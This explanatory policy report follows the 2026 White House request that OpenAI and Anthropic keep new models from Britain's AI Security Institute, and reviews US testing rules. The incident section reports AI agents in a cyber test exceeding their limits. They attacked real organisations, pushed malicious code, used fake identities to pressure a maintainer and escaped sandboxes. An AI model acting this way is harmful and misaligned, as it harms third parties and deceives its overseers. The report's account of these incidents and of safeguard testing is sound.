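The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not publish the framework, so public accounts of its contents come from anonymous people who knew about the meetings.

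They said that the government would review only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter its safeguards. The framework defined a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Three people familiar with the discussions also said that the review would cover only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

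The exemption was probably meant to help American companies compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Trump had said the week before that he did not want restrictions to put the country in second place. But the exemption also covered the Chinese open models that worried Washington most, so only a few American developers faced review. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the September request, both keep their leading models closed. Officials were considering extending the review to open models later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

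Companies could submit a model for up to 30 days before release. It would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model while the government examined it. Officials from different agencies would run the review, and they wanted models as close to release as possible. If AISI had to wait for the review to finish, it might have little time to test the model before launch.

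Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the companies, which had commented on a draft, could not scan or photograph the final version of the document at the August meeting. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the document would change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress made much the same charge.

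### Legal force and the place of allies

Of all these steps, only the export control directive legally compelled a developer to restrict a model.

| Step in 2026 | Force on developers | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Companies entered them voluntarily | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Executive order, 2 June | None; it bound federal agencies | Not mentioned; "trusted partners" undefined |
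| Export control directive, 12 June | Legally binding on Anthropic | Covered all foreign nationals; no known exemption for allies |
| GPT-5.6 limits, 25 June | A request | None named; OpenAI planned to include some international partners |
| Approval of partner lists, July | Disputed; officials called participation voluntary | None named in the reports |
| Closed-model framework, August | Voluntary | Unknown |

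These decisions also affected allied governments. At the start of July, the European Commission was seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be part of the process rather than have controls imposed on them. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that month that the planned standards would clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad.

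After the August meeting, it was still not publicly clear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond to several requests.

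## Why was Claude Mythos 5.1 released without a British test?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first known case of its kind, 23 days before Politico reported the White House's request. Neither Anthropic nor the British government gave a reason in their statements at the time.

There are two plausible explanations. The US government may have told Anthropic to withhold the model from British testers. Or Anthropic may have become wary of British testing after an incident in July, when its previous model, Mythos 5, targeted real people and organisations during an AISI cyber test. The first explanation fits the known facts somewhat better, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

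### A launch for American organisations

Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations", according to a passage Jones quoted from Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

Anthropic planned to relax the model's safeguards through two schemes, one for life scientists and one for cybersecurity specialists. It had developed the first with the US government and had already enrolled some participants. The second did not yet include Mythos 5.1, so even American security specialists could not get the model through it. Anthropic planned to add the model "in the near future", according to its *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities, risks and tests published at the launch.

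About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited the newspaper's finding that Anthropic had declined to submit the model but had given similar American organisations access. Kelly and Jones both called this a first for an Anthropic model. That is hard for outsiders to check because AISI chooses which releases to examine and does not publish all its work.

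Anthropic's sentence about coordination is the best evidence of an American role. It shows that the US government had a say in which organisations would get Mythos 5.1 next, including those inside the United States. But it does not mention AISI or testing before release, and Jones reports no American instruction about the institute.

The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It did not dispute the report or explain it. Kelly wrote that the case had prompted fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. The White House's request was not yet public, so people had little reason to look beyond the companies for an explanation.

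### Who did test the model

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the system card itself. Four outside organisations also tested the model's research abilities and cyber safeguards for Anthropic. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Tester | Version | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | Ability to automate AI research | Probably stronger than public models; below expert level in research judgement |
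| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, seeking working exploits | None from Fable 5.1 alone; four with a weaker model's help |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks, including 200 harmful or dual-use questions | No working exploits; useful information on two questions |

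Other outside groups helped with biology. Frontier Design Group, for example, ran an exercise in which five biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from an engineered disease.

The card's chapters on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and agents name AISI and CAISI as partners of Gray Swan, which built a benchmark with them and with model developers, but not as testers. The benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Gray Swan itself ran the benchmark on Fable 5.1, so AISI's credit for helping to design it does not mean that the institute had the new model.

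These chapters do not mention AISI, but that is only weak evidence that it did not test the model. They do not describe a test by CAISI either, although Anthropic had promised in June to give the US government more early access. If CAISI examined Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left its work out of these chapters and could have left out a British test too. The Financial Times report is better evidence, especially since the Cabinet Office did not dispute it.

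In June, AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Anthropic either lost or dropped AISI as a tester for Fable 5.1, but it kept its contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, which repeated the tasks they had done on Fable 5.

Lack of time probably wasn't the reason. METR, an independent American evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before the release. Ten days would have been enough for automated tests and some manual work on the timetable AISI published in 2024.

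Testing by AISI would also have added to the evidence, because the three organisations that attacked the cyber safeguards worked on Fable 5.1, the version with strict filters. Anthropic itself measured the cyber abilities of the unfiltered model. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes into working exploits in an old version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, but wrote that the model was getting closer to the upper one.

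### The July incident

AISI was running a test of this kind on Mythos 5 when the July incident occurred. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later. AI agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had gone outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

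The institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned action in 10 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm from any run.

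Mythos 5 was the model in nine of the 10 runs that went beyond the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those nine were about one in five of its 43 runs. If the 43 were among the 122 runs that AISI reviewed, the other models together went beyond the test once in 79 runs.

Bot Mutiny reported that AISI had acknowledged that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off some safety filters. In October, AISI (2026) described its work since then on securing its tests, isolating them from outside systems and monitoring them. Anthropic wrote that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

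On 23 October the two organisations published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the episode in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

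Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Why the incident might have mattered

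Anthropic may have had good reasons to be cautious five weeks after the incident. Its model had attacked third parties from a government laboratory, and AISI had made the attack public a week later. On 30 July the company also disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests built by an outside partner, and it later found a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about cyber tests.

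Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it was tightening security for outside testing as its models became more capable. Its blocking classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, now had to stay on during external evaluations. Under this new rule, AISI could not have repeated its July test on Mythos 5.1, though it could still have tested the safeguards.

This rule is weaker evidence about the incident than it first seems. Anthropic attributed it to the models' growing abilities and did not mention AISI. The rule appears in the discussion of prompt injection, where Anthropic does not say whether government testers were exempt. If the rule applied to everyone, it would not explain why American organisations received the model and the British institute did not.

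Anthropic also had a reason to want more outside testing after July. It wrote in the system card that external evaluators, rather than its own alignment tests, had caught the recent cyber incidents. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated this low severity. The partner then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

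The incident also did not end cooperation between Anthropic and AISI. On 9 September, the day Jones and Kelly reported that AISI had not been given access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic announced that it planned to study the transcripts of the July test. The company may, however, have been willing to analyse an old incident with AISI while withholding a new model from it.

### What happened with Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

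Mythos 5 was also a restricted model, and AISI had access to it in late July with its cyber safeguards off. Restricting a model to vetted organisations therefore does not automatically exclude the institute. The June export control directive did not permanently exclude it either, since AISI had access to Mythos 5 the following month.

But the July test took place seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5. It shows that AISI could get a restricted model, but not whether it could get one before release. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April and of Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch are better precedents for early access.

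The timing does not show which of the two explanations is right. If AISI could still get Mythos 5 in late July, whatever kept it from getting Mythos 5.1 probably happened between then and the end of August. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August, the same day White House officials briefed the leading developers on the new framework for government review before release. Either event could have changed Anthropic's plans.

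OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the more useful comparison. AISI tested it before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test designed with the July incident in mind. AISI switched off Astra's cyber filters and used language models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

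By the start of September, then, AISI could run a cyber test on a new model without exposing anyone outside, and at least one American developer, OpenAI, trusted it to do so. This suggests that the incident had not left AISI unable to test. But Anthropic may not have shared OpenAI's trust. OpenAI had less cause for concern because its model had taken only two of the 19 actions in July.

The Astra test is also evidence against a general American ban on British testing at that time. OpenAI classified Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so officials worried about dangerous cyber abilities would have had good reason to include Astra in a ban. They may still have instructed Anthropic alone, since the June export controls had also covered only that company. OpenAI might also have given Astra to AISI before receiving any request.

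Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at launch, including for work in the life sciences. The July incident doesn't explain that limit, since a British cyber test is no reason to exclude foreign biology laboratories, but US government involvement would. If the government was behind the limit, it may also have kept the model from AISI, with or without a specific instruction about the institute. The incident could still have made Anthropic less inclined to argue for an exception.

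On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the newly reported request as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which treats Mythos 5.1 as separate from the request. But if the White House had already approached Anthropic by late August, Mythos 5.1 may have been the first model the request applied to.

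## What did the White House ask OpenAI and Anthropic to do, and how is it known?

ONCD, the White House's cybersecurity policy office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new AI models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Most coverage of the request relies on a Politico report by Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge on 24 September 2026 and a Bloomberg report the next day. The sources who described the request to Politico and Bloomberg were all anonymous.

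### The sources for each claim

Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The other details in the table come from Stan, who summarised the Politico and Bloomberg reports.

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
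|---|---|---|
| The White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until a US review | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, to Politico | No |
| The request came from ONCD | Politico's sources | No |
| The US wants to secure its own systems before partners get the models | The senior US official, to Politico | No |
| Politico's report was correct | A British official, to Bloomberg | No |
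| AISI lacked access to Anthropic's new model | Henry de Zoete, AISI's director | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations | Anthropic, in its launch announcement | Yes |

The two statements on the record concern access to Mythos 5.1. They are consistent with a White House request but don't show that there was one.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, although a senior official had defended the request to Politico anonymously. Neither the companies nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters, and Kelly got no response from the companies before publishing on 25 September. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had confirmed within a day that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

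The evidence that the White House made a request is still strong. The American official justified it rather than denying it, and a British official confirmed the report. The details are less certain because Stan does not specify whether the British official confirmed all of them or only the main point. Politico may therefore be the only source for ONCD's role, though that role is plausible because Axios had also linked ONCD to the GPT-5.6 request.

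### A delay rather than a ban

As Politico described it, the request was to delay AISI's access to a new model until the US government had tested it, not to ban access altogether.

How much this difference mattered would depend on the length of the US review. If a developer gave the US government a model 30 days before launch, the longest period in the administration's voluntary framework, a 10-day review would leave AISI 20 days, enough for the standard tests in its 2024 timetable. A 25-day review would leave time only for automated tests. If the review took all 30 days, AISI would get the model on launch day and could not test it before release, the same result as a ban.

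Even in the last case, a delay would have been better for Britain than a ban. If the developer agreed, AISI could have examined the model with its safeguards off after launch and reported weaknesses for the company to fix.

### How "asked" became "ordered"

Some outlets used stronger language from the first day. On the evening of 24 September, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *СМИ* (2026) with a headline saying the United States had "banned" the companies from sharing models with Britain, though the article quoted Politico as writing that the White House had "asked". The web address of Bloomberg's story the next day contains the words "trump tells".

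By October, several accounts left out the end point. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote on 11 October that the White House had "ordered" American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials, and called this a decision to "block" testing. He was summarising reports in the Telegraph and the Guardian and gave no new evidence that the request had been an order.

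On 12 October, Куницына (2026), in *Британия вернула себе статус привилегированного партнера США в сфере ИИ*, called the measure a ban and wrote that Politico had identified Donald Trump as its author. Stan and RIA Novosti, however, both reported that Politico had named ONCD. That office works for the President, but none of the September accounts contains evidence that he made the decision himself.

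In October, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) still used the word "requested". But it described a request not to share models with AISI "before release", rather than until a US review was finished. On that wording, AISI would have had to wait for the launch even if the US review had finished weeks earlier.

"Asked" is the best-supported word for what the White House did. Politico used it after speaking to a senior official who defended the policy. An order would also have needed a legal basis, such as the export control law behind the June directive to Anthropic, and none of these accounts identifies one. The companies may still have felt they had little choice.

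### What the reports leave open

The date of the request is unknown, but it was no later than 24 September, when Politico reported it. Stan and Reuters do not say when ONCD approached the companies or whether it approached both at once.

It is also unclear whether ONCD put the request in writing, since the accounts quote no letter or email. A written text might show what counted as a "new model" and whether the request covered only the next releases or every later one too. The American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a standing rule.

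The accounts also do not give the length of the US review or name the agency that would carry it out. The review may have been the one in the unpublished August framework, but the 30 days in that framework are only a rough guide to its length.

It is also unclear whether the request limited testing after release. AISI can use a model on general sale like any other customer, but it depends on the developer for versions with weaker safeguards and for restricted models such as Mythos. The request would not have limited later testing if the United States always finished its review before launch, but if a review could continue after launch, AISI might have had to wait for the versions it most needed.

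Other developers may also have received the request, though none of the accounts names a third recipient. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Reuters referred to developers "such as" those two, and Butcher reported in the Telegraph that the reversal also restored AISI's access to Google DeepMind's models. That could mean that the White House had also asked Google to withhold its models. It could equally mean that the White House gave a general permission and the Telegraph listed the main companies it would affect.

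### Timeline, 1 September to 12 October 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, without giving it to AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had already tested |
| 9 September | Several outlets report that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Trump and Burnham meet at the United Nations in New York |
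| 24 September | Politico reports the request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |
| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, is due to give a speech in London on AI security |

### The models released on 22 September

Kelly linked the request to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. After describing their launch, he wrote that the White House had reportedly asked the companies not to share "these" until US authorities had tested them. Stan and Reuters, working from the same Politico story, refer only to "new" models and do not mention those three models.

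Kelly's wording is also imprecise. He lists three models, then writes that US officials wanted to review "both" before the companies shared them with international partners. He may have assumed that Politico's "new models" were the ones released two days earlier.

The dates make Kelly's version harder to accept, though not impossible. All three models were out by the time Politico published its story, and ONCD would have had to make the request before 22 September to keep them from AISI before launch. If the US government had finished testing them by then, the request would no longer have applied to them. If it had not, it would be odd for the companies to launch models that they had agreed to keep from British testers for security reasons. The most plausible way for Kelly to be right is that the US review ended just before the launch and left AISI no time for its own tests.

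### Mythos 5.1 and the date of the request

Other accounts attribute the withholding of Mythos 5.1 to the request. Butcher wrote that the White House's order came "last month", meaning September, and prompted Anthropic to restrict access to the model. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the decision to late September and says that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 afterwards.

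A request made in late September can't be why AISI had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, because Anthropic released the model on 1 September. Kommersant probably mistook the date of Politico's story for the date of the request.

Stan's summary of Politico is more careful, saying that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far" and that the company did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI. This implies a connection but doesn't establish which came first. Earlier coverage, such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), made withholding the model sound like Anthropic's own choice, but the company could have been acting on a request that was still private.

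If the request caused the withholding, ONCD must have approached Anthropic in August or earlier. The American official's description of an existing policy is consistent with that timing. AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra is also consistent with it, provided the US government finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to examine it before the 3 September launch.

However, the request alone can't fully explain the limits on access to Mythos 5.1. It reportedly concerned one British agency, while Anthropic's launch excluded every organisation outside the United States. The request should also have stopped applying to Mythos 5.1 once the US review was over. If AISI still lacked the model in late September, more than three weeks after its release to American organisations, then either the review was still going on or something else was keeping the model from Britain.

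It is also possible that ONCD made the request in September, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for other reasons, and that the request prolonged the wait. An earlier request seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the official's remark about existing policy, but no source gives a date that would settle the question.

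## Do the reasons the White House gave explain the request?

The White House's reasons explain why it wanted the US government to examine new American models before foreign testers did, but not as well why AISI had to wait until the US government had finished.

The senior official who defended the request to Politico said it was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy with every new frontier model. According to Stan, the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Only this last reason suggests that early British access could do harm.

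### The case for a head start

Attackers can exploit a software flaw until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. A model that is good at finding flaws therefore gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If defenders have it first, they can find and fix flaws before anyone else learns of them.

As an invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, and the software's makers can repair 20 a day. A 10-day head start would let them repair 200 before anyone else had the model, and a 30-day head start would let them repair 600. Anyone else who gets the model in that time might find one of the remaining flaws or have the details stolen.

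The White House made the request as officials were weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models after a series of incidents, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The danger was real enough for the White House to launch its clearinghouse for software flaws in July, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

A defender of the request could add that AISI is an unusual early user. It often works with a model's safeguards off, and some of its findings go to national security agencies. Britain and the United States run much of the same software, so a flaw AISI found would often exist in both countries. Even friendly governments sometimes keep such flaws secret for their own intelligence work.

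This argument fits Mythos 5.1 best. American organisations received that model first and could start repairing their systems while foreign ones waited. If Washington wanted to protect that head start, it had a reason to keep the model from AISI even after the launch, which might explain why AISI still lacked it in late September. But the request reportedly applied only until the US government had tested a model, and testing does not repair the flaws that the model can find. In the invented example, 400 flaws would remain after 30 days.

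The argument is weaker for models on general sale. Anyone can buy such a model on launch day, so the American head start ends that day regardless of what AISI does. The public version has safeguards that AISI's version may lack, but AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has examined, and others may do the same.

### What a British test would add to the risk

A developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them its weights. The testers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can record what they do and end their access. AISI probably tests most closed American models this way. If so, its tests would do little to help anyone steal the weights.

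The test could still cause harm in other ways. Someone could steal AISI's findings, or the model could act outside the test, as Mythos 5 did in July. But by the time AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it could run such a test entirely in simulation.

British testing can also make Americans safer, because AISI reports weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before American customers use the model. And AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, so giving it access to Mythos 5.1 would probably add few people to those at American companies who already had it.

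The United States also trusted Britain with sensitive military technology that same month. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 22 September 2026) announced that the two countries had fired an American torpedo from a British undersea drone for the first time. Burnham also said their new defence partnership on AI would help protect critical infrastructure. So general distrust of Britain is an unlikely motive. But the partnership was between defence ministries, and ONCD may have applied a stricter standard to new AI models.

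### Was it the policy for every model?

If the official meant that the United States had always kept new models from AISI until it had tested them itself, the record contradicts this. AISI tested Mythos Preview around the time it was announced in April, and tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June. In early May, US officials were still discussing whether the government should get first access to new models, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* compared the system they were considering to Britain's.

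KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported at the time that the request to limit GPT-5.6 came in late June, before the framework for voluntary reviews existed. A settled policy could therefore have been no more than a few months old by September. It also did not cover every frontier model, because GigaLaw reported that officials planned to review only closed ones.

The official may have meant only that the US government now looks at each new American model before foreign governments do. AISI's test of Astra fits that reading if American testers had already finished with the model. But that would also mean Britain still tested Astra before its release, after the United States had gone first.

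Outsiders cannot check the official's claim against the written framework because the White House kept it private (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### How a 30-day review would affect British testing

Whether Britain could test second and still finish before release depends on when the developer hands over the model. The example below rests on four assumptions:

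- The US review takes 30 days, the longest period in the voluntary framework.
- The launch date does not move.
- AISI receives the model as soon as its wait is over.
- The developer needs the last seven days before launch to fix what the testers find.

Only the 30-day figure comes from public reports, and a real review might be shorter. AISI's useful time is the number of days from the handover to the US government until the launch, minus AISI's wait and another seven days.

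| Arrangement | Handover to US, days before launch | AISI's wait | Useful days for AISI | What would probably fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI waits for the full review | 30 | 30 days | 0 | Nothing |
| AISI starts after the first 10 days | 30 | 10 days | 13 | Automated tests, perhaps some manual work |
| Both governments test at once | 30 | None | 23 | Automated and manual tests |
| Handover 15 days earlier; AISI waits | 45 | 30 days | 8 | Automated tests |
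| Handover 30 days earlier; AISI waits | 60 | 30 days | 23 | Automated and manual tests |

The last column uses AISI's 2024 timetable. None of these arrangements leaves comfortable time for full expert red teaming, which takes several weeks.

The United States could therefore review models first without excluding Britain. An earlier handover would be expensive for developers, because a nearly finished model would go unsold while competitors released theirs. It would also conflict with officials' wish to examine models as close to release as possible. In May the White House considered 90-day access, which would have left AISI 53 useful days after a 30-day review, but it dropped the idea.

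Letting AISI start partway through the review would not require an earlier handover. AISI could begin once American testers had finished examining the model's cyber abilities. It could also start on biology straight away, using a version with the cyber filters on. This seems technically feasible, because Anthropic already relaxes its safeguards separately for life scientists and for cybersecurity specialists.

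A request limited to cyber testing would have served the stated security aim almost as well. The White House may have wanted more than that aim required, or ONCD, a cybersecurity office, may not have considered AISI's other work.

### National control of a strategic technology

The official's first words, "Because they're American companies", suggest another motive. The administration may regard the best American models as national assets and want to decide which foreigners see them, regardless of whether those foreigners pose a risk.

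The events of the summer support this explanation. The June export controls covered all foreigners, with no known exception for allies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described power over access moving from the companies to the government. In September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

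David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought this kind of control was a mistake. After the June restrictions on Anthropic and GPT-5.6, he said Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported the remarks, which he made three months before the request about AISI became public.

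His objection applies less directly to the request. AISI is a tester rather than a large customer, so the companies lose few sales by making it wait and need not delay a launch. But allies that cannot examine American models for themselves have less reason to rely on them. National control is still the best-supported alternative explanation, because the official came close to stating it and it fits what the administration had done since June.

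### Bargaining leverage

Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, said that Britain had "special access" to American models through AISI, and that this was partly why the government would want to "remain in lock step" with the United States, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He was discussing why Burnham had not joined a European-led initiative on AI rules, and did not accuse Washington of using access as a threat. But if access is part of the reason Britain stays aligned with the United States, withholding it could put pressure on Britain.

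The two governments had several issues to bargain over, including the technology deal and Britain's Digital Services Tax, which they were still negotiating. Burnham also wanted American air-defence missiles for Ukraine and hoped to avoid criticism of Britain's ban on trade with Israeli settlements, according to *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story does not connect any of these issues to AI models.

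There is therefore little evidence that the White House made the request to gain leverage. A threat works only if the other side knows what it has to concede, and no known American demand accompanied the request. The official presented the request as routine policy. The White House could have made demands in private, but other disputes are not evidence that it did.

### Doubts about AISI's security

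The July incident, in which a model attacked outsiders during an AISI test, gave American officials an obvious reason to worry about the institute's security.

But a US review would not make AISI's systems any safer. If officials distrusted AISI's security, one would expect them to demand improvements, or to ask for a ban until AISI had made them. A delay makes sense on security grounds only if the United States planned to repair its own systems in the meantime, which is the head-start argument again.

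American companies had also lost control of models during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents of their own, as Roytburg notes. These cases may have made the White House more cautious about testing in general, but they are not a reason to single out the British institute.

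### Disagreement over global AI rules

Trump and Burnham took opposing positions on AI at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He said the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and watch it through the Department of Justice, Hits Radio reported.

Trump also mocked warnings about AI, saying they came from the people who had predicted catastrophe from climate change, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026). He accepted that the technology brought "challenges", but said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

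Burnham spoke a few hours later. He said AI had immense potential in healthcare, education and defence, but governments had to heed the industry's warnings about a threat to humanity's existence. Elected governments, he said, should make the fundamental decisions. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". He said these would ensure "the transparency and access we need", a phrase directly relevant to AISI's work.

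Hits Radio wrote that the speech put Burnham on a "collision course" with Trump. British officials had also told AI companies that they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to require this by law. An administration opposed to international oversight might not want to help a foreign institute central to such plans. Kommersant reported Trump's remarks about "globalist" interference alongside the official reasons for the request, but did not report that he was talking about AISI.

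There are good reasons to doubt the connection. AISI is a national body that tests by invitation and cannot block a release, so it is hardly a global scheme of control. Burnham had also kept his distance from the initiative led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries. The request seems somewhat more likely to date from August or earlier, in which case his speech cannot have prompted it, although US officials may already have known his views.

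The October reversal is mixed evidence. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, interpreted it as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety efforts, which suggests that the request had been part of a harder stance. But Butcher reported that Britain was still preparing to call for international regulation at the time of the reversal. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always retain control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If his campaign for global rules had been the main reason for the request, it would be surprising for Washington to restore access while the campaign continued.

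## How did OpenAI and Anthropic respond, and could they have refused?

Neither company is known to have said whether it agreed to the request. Anthropic appears to have complied, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model. Judging by the published texts, both could lawfully have refused, but Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the US government could impose a binding order.

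### Anthropic's response

According to Stan's summary, Politico reported that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far". The cautious wording may mean that Politico inferred the agreement from AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. That would be weak evidence, because Anthropic could have had other reasons for withholding the model.

Anthropic declined to comment on the request and did not immediately respond to Reuters about the reversal in October. The closest it has come to explaining its decision is a launch-day sentence about working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, which it wrote before the request became public.

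Kelly counts a second withheld model, which would mean that Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 5.5 from AISI, but the only evidence he gives about that model is Politico's report.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI declined to comment on the September request, although it had confirmed and criticised the June request to limit GPT-5.6. Silence was easier in September because the request affected only one agency, whereas the June request had kept customers waiting for a product and OpenAI had to tell them something.

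OpenAI had given AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra. Kelly wrote that AISI "won't be granted access" to new models from either company, but his headline was only that the companies "could" withhold them. He reported no case of OpenAI doing so. OpenAI may have agreed to the request but had no model ready for AISI before the reversal on 11 October. Or it may have withheld an unreleased model without anyone reporting it.

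### What the companies had promised Britain

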